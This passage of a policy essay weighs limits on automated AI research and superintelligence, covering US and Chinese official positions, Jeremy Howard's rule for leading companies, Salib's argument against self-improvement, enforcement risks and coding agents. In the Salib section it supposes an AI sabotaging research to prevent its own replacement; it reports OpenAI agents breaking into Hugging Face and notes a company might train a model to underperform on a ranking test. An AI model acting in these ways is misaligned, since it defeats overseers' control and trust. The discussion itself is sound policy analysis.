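The United States would give up its lead. American companies could keep running their existing models, but they could no longer use their extra money, chips and staff to train better ones, and China would have an equal veto over the rules. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they consider the lead worth little compared with the danger. An American president who doubted the danger would see this as a large concession for very little in return.

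Inspections could also leak secrets. Foreign inspectors would examine the code and data for medium-sized training runs and might visit data centres that also hold military or personal information. The treaty would forbid inspectors to remove data from a training site and would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive ones. But these checks would give a rival less assurance, so the two countries would have to choose between protecting their secrets and trusting the agreement.

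Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and control computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give a handful of people control of the world's most powerful technology.

They also accept that neither government is ready to sign. MIRI suggests the two countries begin by tracking chips and research at home, then warn each other of major training runs, and negotiate binding limits only later. Barnett argues that supporters of milder rules need those early steps too, because slowing AI development or steering it in a safer direction requires largely the same chip monitoring as stopping it.

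## The case against fixing such a limit

The Trump administration opposes limits on AI in general, so it has had little reason to discuss narrow ones separately. It mainly argues that the United States is ahead of China and would lose its lead by holding back.

### The American lead

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, President Trump said in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The next day, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, Trump called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take over the world, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. On 29 September he said the race with China would have no "second place". He and Xi had just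 agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said about cooperating, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

Trump repeated his opposition on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, in a meeting that Xi chaired. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, meaning superintelligence. He explained that the United States did not want "to do anything to destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to the fullest published version of the remarks, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

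Most reports of the speech quote Trump as saying "globalist", but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has "robust". Of the two, only an objection to "robust" regulation would cover a purely American law. The phrase "anything to control or stifle" seems to cover both American and globalist regulation. Trump did not name any particular rule he opposed.

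His worry about the lead is reasonable for some kinds of limit. If American companies are nine months ahead and both countries stop at the same ceiling, the lead disappears nine months after the first American company reaches it. A shared speed limit would preserve the lead, as long as China kept to the limit and did not copy American models. If both countries developed AI at half their former pace, the gap in ability would stay the same, and China would need 18 months rather than nine to reach the current American level. A limit on American companies alone would shrink the lead every month.

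Amodei's answer is to tighten chip controls until China agrees to a verifiable limit. That works only if the controls slow China about as much as the limit slows the United States, and nobody knows whether they would. At the APEC summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney took the opposite view to Trump's, calling the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", Daily Sabah reported.

The disagreement is also about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Trump seems to put the risk of losing control near zero. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). They are estimating slightly different risks, and neither can prove his estimate. But people who disagree this much about the risk can both appeal to the national interest and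 support opposite policies.

### Leaving restraint to the companies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and said he would support that decision. But Amodei's call looked to him like "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious, saying that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with theirs, because he suggested that regulation would ruin the leading companies rather than protect them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

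The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against licences and audits than against a waiting period, because licences and audits cost a small company proportionally more. Amodei's proposed wait would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a newcomer could keep working while the leaders waited. The leaders might still benefit if other parts of the law were expensive to follow, or if the wait began to apply to a newcomer just as that company became a threat to them.

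Sacks also said that the executives were protecting themselves, because they would face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism of their motives, but it also suggests letting the courts punish harm instead of setting a limit. That probably works for damage a company can pay for, but it works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. And a company that uses a model only for its own research has not sold a product that could injure a customer.

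The administration prefers voluntary restraint. On 29 September Trump announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord on internal and external reviews, and praised their "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, and Altman said its pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Companies do sometimes restrain themselves, but one that holds back alone may lose ground to its competitors, and it can start again whenever it likes. Trump added that the Department of Justice and the FBI already provide regulation. They can investigate crimes, but it is not obviously a crime for a company to let its agents design its next model.

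### Howard's rule for the leading company

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, is more worried about who gets to use the best models. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), he criticised Anthropic for using its top model for frontier research while, by his account, promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same. He argued that this advances the frontier and concentrates power, because only the leading company gets the best tool for building the next model.

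Howard proposed that whichever company has the top-ranked model should keep it out of its own frontier research while letting all others use it. The frontier would then stand still by definition, he wrote. The rule is his challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown. He himself would rather open self-improvement up to as many people as possible than slow it.

To see how the rule would work, suppose a company can raise its model's score by 3 points every three months if it is allowed to use the best available model for research, and cannot improve it otherwise.

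| Starting scores | Top score after a year without the rule | Top score after a year with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 85 | 112 | 100 |
| 100 and 98 | 112 | 106 |
| 100, 99 and 98 | 112 | 108 |

When one company is far ahead, the frontier stays where it is, as Howard intended. When two are nearly equal, the second reaches 101 after three months, becomes the leader and has to abstain. The first then uses its rival's new model to reach 103. They keep taking turns, so the frontier advances at half its usual pace. With three close competitors, only one has to abstain at a time, so the pace falls by a third. In practice it would fall less, because the leader could continue with human researchers and its older models.

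The limit would also give companies a reason to prefer second place, because a company just behind the leader could use every model, including its own. A company might therefore withhold its best model or train it to do badly on the ranking test. If two companies led on different tests, each could claim that the other should abstain.

A regulator could repair the rule by requiring every company within, say, 5 points of the top to abstain. The frontier would then stay still in all three cases. But this would be a process limit on all the frontier companies, much like Amodei's waiting period without an end date. Howard's argument is therefore stronger against restricting customers' access than against limiting what companies do internally. It also counts against an outcome limit, under which a company could reserve its best lawful model for its own research. Anthropic's later 14-day rule addresses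 a small part of his criticism.

Wide access has a drawback for anyone who wants a slowdown, because it helps followers catch up, including companies and governments that observe no limit. In the example, the company that starts at 85 catches up after 15 months, and the rule then becomes much less effective.

### Whether AI would choose to improve itself

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions whether regulators are worrying about the right event. Standard accounts of AI risk assume that a system able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes three arguments against this assumption.

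First, an AI system would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, since the successor might not share its goals. He imagines a system that learns to value bending metal into paper clips. It trains a better system on the same rewards, but the new system discovers casting, learns to value that instead, and competes with the first for metal. Something similar has happened in experiments. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

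Salib's second claim is that AI systems will probably understand this danger before they can improve themselves, and will learn to improve themselves before they can align the result. He considers all six orders in which these three abilities could arrive and thinks the easiest will come first. Most people can grasp the risk, only a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

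Third, Salib argues that AI systems could cooperate to resist self-improvement even if each feared that another would go ahead. They might show one another their code, exact copies might predict one another's choices, and at first there would be few of them to coordinate. He does not conclude that regulation is unnecessary, but he wants more of it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and biological weapons.

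These claims are much weaker when people order the improvement. Salib is writing about systems that improve themselves on their own initiative, whereas companies in 2026 tell their agents to do AI research. He acknowledges that people could improve AI by using systems that are unaware of their own situation, and calls this a serious danger. He also says people could push AI far beyond human ability by running millions of cooperating copies of a human-level system, which is close to what Chan and colleagues fear. His first two claims therefore weaken the case for the 2024 Beijing statement's rule against AI improving itself without permission, but have little bearing on the case for a waiting period or a cap on AI's share of research.

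Events since 2024 also fit Salib's prediction poorly. GPT-4 could already explain why an AI takes a risk by creating a better one, yet later models do a growing share of Anthropic's research. Salib could reply that these models have no stable goals to protect, or that they cannot yet improve themselves without help.

Salib's third claim may support a limit. An AI trying to prevent its own replacement could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results, and he suggests that this might stop people from building a superintelligence. But a company could not rely on such sabotage, and an AI that secretly ruined its developer's research would already be out of control. The risk of sabotage is a reason to supervise automated research closely.

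Researchers who expect diminishing returns have a simpler reason to think the limit has the wrong target. If r, the measure of those returns, is below 1, which the estimates do not rule out, a limit would delay useful work to prevent an explosion that would not have happened anyway. However, even a burst of progress that faded on its own might be too fast for regulators to keep up with. The uncertainty is a better argument for a limit that governments can easily lift than for having no limit.

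### Unequal enforcement

Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow every company except a favoured one. This could happen even under a mild rule. Under Amodei's waiting period, officials would have to decide whether each new model was "significantly more capable". Suppose they always said yes for one company and no for its rival. If each model took four months of work, and the 90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, the first company would produce four models in 28 months and its rival seven. Each decision might look like a reasonable reading of the test results. Officials could also exempt a favoured company's research by classifying it as military, or give the company secrets that inspectors had learned at other companies.

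The American government has already acted against individual AI companies. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from government use, and export controls in June then led the company to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In September Trump boasted of his power over AI companies and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". This doesn't prove that officials punished Anthropic for its views, since they feared that users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards and also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Anthropic would have some reason to doubt that this administration would apply a vague rule fairly.

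Supporters of a limit could use the same facts to argue for a law. Officials relied on export controls in June because, as The Straits Times notes, the United States has no AI-specific safety laws. A statute with a fixed waiting period, one threshold for every company, published reasons and a quick appeal to the courts might leave less room for favouritism than the present arrangement. For this to work, Congress would also have to restrict the older powers, or a hostile administration could use both. Precise rules are easier to evade, so legislators would have to decide how much evasion to accept in return for protection against abuse.

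## What Chinese officials, experts and companies say

Americans who oppose a limit often argue that China would ignore it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he hears that the United States should slow down before it builds something that escapes control, but that it cannot unless China does too, and China will not. The argument depends on this last claim, which Thompson says people in the AI industry often make while admitting that they are not experts on China.

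Chinese statements on AI are hard to summarise because the speakers differ so much in authority. Xi Jinping's speeches set the line that officials repeat. A ministry speaks for the government, but mostly within its own field. The Communist Party's newspapers and journals print near-official statements alongside the opinions of individual professors. Scientists speak for themselves, although their views carry more weight when a Party newspaper publishes them. Executives describe what their companies are building, which is weak evidence of what the government would allow. No Chinese leader or ministry appears to have proposed a ban on superintelligence or a limit on automated AI research, so what the government would accept can only be inferred from statements on other subjects.

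### Leaders and ministries

Xi wants AI to stay "always under human control". He made four points at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. One was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep the technology safe and controllable. The others concerned open innovation, exchange between civilisations and global governance.

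To someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, the phrase amounts to a ban on building one. But an official who sees control as an engineering problem could accept it and still build systems of any ability, as long as safety work kept up. In his memo to the White House, Jason Van Beek also based his argument on human control, but he asked for a moratorium to protect it, which Xi does not seem to have done.

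China's official guidance treats control more as an engineering problem. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, lists loss of human control as a danger of AI and recommends precautions that depend on the level of risk. The framework is not law, and it does not limit how capable a model may be.

The fullest recent statement by a minister came from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September 2026 he published an article in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, that listed six risks, starting with the threat to the Party's rule. He wrote that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat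 warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen feared that hostile forces would use it to fabricate rumours cheaply and in bulk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, imagined a fake video of Xi making an announcement, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

Chen next cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though Martin notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His other concerns were espionage, foreign restrictions on technology, weaker social control and the use of AI in war, according to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) ("China's double fear of artificial intelligence"), which relays a Newsweek report. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different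 from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. He also ignored Amodei's call for a slowdown, published the day before, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit.

This order of risks is some evidence of the leadership's priorities, but it also reflects Chen's job of finding enemies. A science minister might have given a different list. Chen's remedies were mostly domestic. He wanted more Party control of AI and stricter supervision, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with his request for a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling the risks. Such a system could one day include a limit on automated research, because a government that licenses and inspects AI companies already has most of what it would need to enforce one.

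However, Chen gave no sign of wanting Chinese companies to slow down. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a post on his translation blog, Cowhig (2026) presents the article alongside the government's "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. One of the plan's aims is to automate research and development in science and engineering. That is much broader than AI systems designing other AI systems, but officials who promote it may be reluctant to restrain automated AI research.

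Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read Chen's article as a warning before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Infobae, he told the New York Times that the Chinese government saw AI safety in terms of rivalry rather than as a shared humanitarian mission, and that it would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. If he is right, foreign inspections would be the hardest part of any treaty for China to accept, and it could agree to forgo superintelligence but still refuse to let Americans inspect its data centres.

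The Foreign Ministry usually handles replies to foreigners. In September the government dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering" (Thorbecke), and Rao (2026) summarised its position in the headline *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. *China's Spy Chief*, in the Chiang Rai Times, attributes the reply to a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who said that containing China's technology sector was in nobody's interest. The Chiang Rai Times is a small local news site, so its attribution deserves some caution, but the rejection itself is well attested.

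### The Party press

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a much starker warning than Chen's. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

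Readers disagree about how much the article's warning means. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some Chinese readers take it that way. A burst might be only a period of rapid progress, without a self-reinforcing loop. But this translation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the warning also refers to a threat to survival, which ordinary rapid progress would not obviously pose. The more important dispute is whether the article reflects official policy. Some people may read it as the journal's own view rather than a policy shift, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that it does not call for slowing down.

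In a May article in *Qiushi*, Yu Xiaohui (2026), the president of a government research academy for information technology, presented faster AI development as a strategic question for China. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) argued in its sister magazine, *Hongqi Wengao*, that AI is a tool and not another kind of mind. He described the panic about machines replacing people as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

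After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong wrote on 24 July that they were like a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. He concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real danger. He wanted leading companies to develop AI prudently and to set clear boundaries on what agents may decide. But he said the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop and use AI, and he blamed the attack partly on America's market-led approach.

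Between June and November, these publications went from calling the fear a misunderstanding to printing it as a warning. The attack on Hugging Face is a plausible reason. But different people wrote the articles, so the change may reflect what editors would print as much as what anyone believed. The advice about speed hardly changed, and none of the four articles recommends that China slow down. If the November article did signal a new policy, its language would probably appear soon in a speech by Xi, a Central Committee document or a ministry's rules. Until then, the article is better evidence that the Party permits people to express this fear than that it intends to act on it.

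*Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, carries less weight than *Qiushi*. On 10 September, according to *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), it relayed an Axios report in which three Anthropic researchers warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Three days later, Vesti reports, it wrote that Amodei's essay looked reasonable but had a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI. It objected to the recommendations that would cut China off from American hardware and know-how. The two articles are compatible, since an editor can believe both that AI is dangerous and that an American company is using the danger to hold back its competitors.

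### Scientists and policy researchers

The clearest Chinese call for restraint comes from Zeng Yi, a computer scientist who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. On 9 January 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue about superintelligence between Zeng and one of its commentators. Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to chase quick results and lead humanity into irreversible danger.

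Developers now teach models to behave well by having people rate their answers. Zeng thinks this method will probably fail with a superintelligence, and he would rather have systems that develop their own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. In the same dialogue, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu reprinted, he says that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone requires cooperation. He wants an efficient international body with the power to carry out its decisions.

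Zeng said that advanced countries in particular had a duty to prevent the "blind" development of superintelligence while there were no rules. This fits the government's view that the United States is the reckless one, which may be one reason a Party newspaper could print it. Still, the newspaper published an argument for slowing down, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) repeated it in English the next month under the words "Better slow than sorry". An editor's note there mentioned the open letter to prohibit superintelligence. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July, Zeng went further, saying that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

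Zeng, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin all signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. Yao won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Yao and Zhang are also two of the four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the 2024 Beijing statement against AI improving itself without human approval. All three are eminent and have access to officials. Their signatures show that support for a narrow limit is not purely Western, but do not commit the Chinese government to anything.

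The dialogues have recently turned to threats that governments find easier to discuss. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that within a year groups with limited technical skill might acquire some of the hacking abilities of states, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute that Zhang founded. A Chinese security official could fully agree with that warning, which closely matches one of Chen's main fears.

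Some Chinese specialists doubt that a fixed line is the right tool. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, would rather have graded responses than a single red line. Under such a scheme, a company whose AI agents began running their own experiments might first have to report it, then accept closer monitoring, and only later stop. This avoids having to choose one threshold that is neither too early nor too late. But it gives a rival government less certainty, because the two governments could disagree at every stage about how serious the situation was.

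The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025), by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, sets two kinds of limit. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs stronger precautions and controlled deployment. Red lines mark intolerable risks, and crossing one calls for suspending development, deployment or both. In July 2025 the laboratory tested leading models for dangers including uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and found that none had crossed a red line.

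This framework is probably the closest Chinese counterpart to the safety conditions that Amodei proposed for companies in November 2026. It would let automated research grow until tests showed a serious danger. But it is voluntary, and the tests covered models more than a year older than those now doing part of Anthropic's research.

Some people in both countries also have practice in working out details together. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to the Tsinghua centre's report of June 2026. Xiao Qian, who co-wrote the report, describes safety as a subject the two countries should not neglect in their relations. The two sides have each published glossaries of AI terms, which would matter a great deal in an agreement that depended on the meaning of "superintelligence".

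### Companies

Chinese executives talk openly about using AI to improve AI. According to jacquesthibs, the AI developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

"Fully self-training" might mean that a model writes its own exercises and marks its own answers while engineers decide when to train it and on what, which would extend what most frontier companies already do. Or it might mean that a system plans and runs the whole process. A rule requiring human approval would allow the first version if staff approved each training run, and would probably forbid the second. Zhipu may also be using the phrase as advertising, since developers want investors to expect a large advance from their next model.

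Alibaba has been the most explicit about pursuing superintelligence. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual Apsara conference that this was the goal and that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point. He described AI first learning from people, then helping them, and eventually improving itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba sells the cloud computing this would require, so Wu has a commercial reason to promise such progress.

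Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence, and suspects that this shapes how they think about risk. Wu's speech is a counterexample, at least in its rhetoric, though a company can name superintelligence as a goal without having thought hard about what would happen if it arrived. Chinese executives showed little public alarm in September 2026. While Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for or endorsing a slower pace, their Chinese counterparts stayed quiet on the subject, as Halter (2026) observes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*.

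Being behind in the race gives Chinese companies another reason to dislike limits on automated AI research. Yang concedes in the June article that China still depends on foreigners for the most advanced training chips. A company that cannot buy enough chips has to get more out of those it has, and automated research is a promising way to find more efficient methods. If it had to keep agents out of its research, it would lose one of its few ways of catching up. A ban on superintelligence would restrict it much less in the near term, because its models would still be some way below the banned level.

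### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI between their governments, the Tsinghua centre reports. When they met in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

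The incident channel has no published definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into computers in either country without permission. For the channel to work, each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

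A channel like this could help after another Hugging Face attack, but it would give little warning of an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company handed all its research to AI agents and they worked as intended, doubling the pace of progress every few months. The company would have no incident to report, such as a break-in or a hospital closure. To cover that case, the governments would also have to exchange information about how AI research is going.

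Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the one concrete example. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. The commitment seems to go beyond Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 commitment, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the governments have not explained what involvement requires. If clicking an approval button is enough, the commitment could fail in practice, as could a rule on research.

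Bessent's rule referred to "SI", which has caused confusion because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. His rule therefore covers the targeting software in a present-day drone as well as any future machine smarter than its makers. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is likewise about AI in general. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement of 26 September called the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Journalists now have to specify which meaning they intend. When Meta's Alexander Wang warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he was not using the word as the president does, to mean AI.

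This ambiguity could cause serious problems in a treaty. Under the American definition, a clause limiting "SI" would restrict the software that analyzes hospital scans. An American official might read a clause limiting "superintelligence" as a ban on the whole industry, while a Chinese official might read it as a ban on something nobody had yet built. Drafters would need a different term, or a definition detailed enough that the choice of term didn't matter.

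Neither government has announced an agreement that limits superintelligence or automated AI research. The September terms cover talks and warnings, and the one specific commitment from November is about weapons. "Joint guardrails" could become a limit on development, but Trump had told the APEC summit a day earlier that he opposed global regulation of AI. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

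Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow at present. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for now was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

### Whether the Chinese government would accept a narrow limit

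There is a reasonable case that it would, because the Party cares above all about staying in power, and a system that nobody controls would threaten its rule more than any fake video. In the earlier invented example, a government whose rival abstained had to be about 91% sure of keeping control before building made sense. If it thought losing control was ten times as bad, it would have to be 99% sure. Xi's insistence on human control, Zeng's dialogue in *People's Daily* and the *Qiushi* warning all suggest that people near the top are at least familiar with the idea of losing control.

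The opposing view is that Chinese leaders see a limit as a way to make America's lead permanent. Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to impose controls on technology, "monopolize" standards and build closed systems, NDTV Profit reports. General-purpose AI has also long been an official goal. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, traces it to a State Council plan of July 2017, and the following year Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the government began to treat AI as an even more important source of economic growth, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

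This view explains more of what officials did in September. But they were reacting to Amodei's whole programme, which combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls and an explicit aim of keeping democracies ahead. *Global Times* aimed its criticism at the controls. Officials may have objected to only part of the programme, so their reaction is little evidence of how China would respond to a limit proposed on its own.

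China has more to gain from a ban on superintelligence than from a waiting period that binds both countries, because a ban would let Chinese companies narrow the American lead while a waiting period would preserve it. That advantage would disappear if chip controls kept Chinese companies from ever building the most capable models the ban allowed, since American companies would then have the best lawful models.

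*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 the Chinese government has tightened control when it believed China's technology and economy were strong, and favoured growth when it believed they were behind. If this pattern holds, China would be most willing to accept a limit once its companies had caught up with American ones, which is when an American president worried about the lead would find it hardest to offer one.

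On balance, the public evidence fits a Chinese government that fears losing control of AI, wants to keep developing it, and distrusts American proposals to slow down. Such a government might agree to prohibit superintelligence but refuse to restrict automated research. The United States could test this fairly directly by offering a ban without new chip controls, but the Trump administration has not done so.

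## Whether commercial coding agents can be told apart from automated AI research

A government that agreed to restrict automated AI research would have to specify which software and activities the restriction covers. Coding agents make this difficult because companies sell them for writing ordinary software, but the same agents can write training code, run experiments and fix failed runs.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) published the log of one such job in *PostTrainBench*. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, one H100 chip, ten hours and a small Google model that had only been pretrained, and asked it to make the model better at writing short programs. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep the test questions out of the data. Its first training run timed out at 38% complete, so it cut the number of examples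 by nine-tenths and started again. When the tests crashed, it worked out that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%, and using the agent had cost $4.62.

A bank whose overnight data job had crashed would want almost the same help. The agent's work counted as AI research only because the program it was fixing trained a model. A rule applied to an agent's actions one at a time would therefore not easily distinguish the two tasks.

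### One research project, task by task

Epoch AI divides frontier AI research into six phases, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses them to classify what the company's researchers ask agents to do. Suppose a team at a frontier company thinks a new way of choosing training examples would make its next model better at long programming tasks. The table shows roughly what the project would need.

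| Phase | Task | Could an ordinary coding agent do it? | Research judgement needed | Frontier developer's computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose this idea over 40 others | Hardly | A lot | No |
| Design | Plan a comparison that would show whether it works | Partly | A lot | No |
| Build | Write the selection program and training code | Yes | A little | No |
| Run | Train 20 small models and repair failed runs | Yes | A little | No |
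| Run | Repeat the best version at full scale | Partly | Some | Yes |
| Analyze | Decide whether the improvement is real | Partly | A lot | No |
| Communicate | Write up the results and recommend a change | Mostly | Some | No |

The middle of the project is ordinary software work. A program that selects training examples is similar to one that removes duplicate customers from a bank's database. The beginning and end are harder to hand over to agents. If the new examples improve the small models by 2%, someone has to decide whether that was luck, whether the gain would hold in a much larger model, and whether finding out is worth using the company's chips for a week. The agents have done most of their work before the full-scale run, which is the only step that needs computing power few companies have.

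OpenAI's records fit this division. Between January and August 2026, its researchers' use of agents grew in every phase. Code was the main use in January. Technical help and monitoring of runs grew noticeably afterwards, and several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall. One team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, but that fraction probably understates their part in planning, because a plan may take one page and the code to carry it out thousands of lines.

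Research can speed up considerably even if people stay in charge of the judgement. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Suppose a ten-week project consists of seven weeks of engineering and three of judgement. If agents do the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 weeks. If they did the engineering instantly, the project would still take three weeks, so the speed-up could not go much above threefold. That limit would last only as long as the agents needed human judgement.

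### What researchers expected

Many researchers expect the step from coding to AI research to be small. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

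Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of research projects while people directed it, and finally run whole projects. A scientist at a frontier company said that a model "really good at coding is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). But 15 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

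Many also expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. Field and colleagues give the figure as 17 of 25 interviewees in their abstract, but their detailed results show a lower share. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. As reasons to keep models internal, twelve interviewees mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten pointed out that chips serving customers are not available for research. Ten mentioned companies' need for revenue and investment as a reason to release them.

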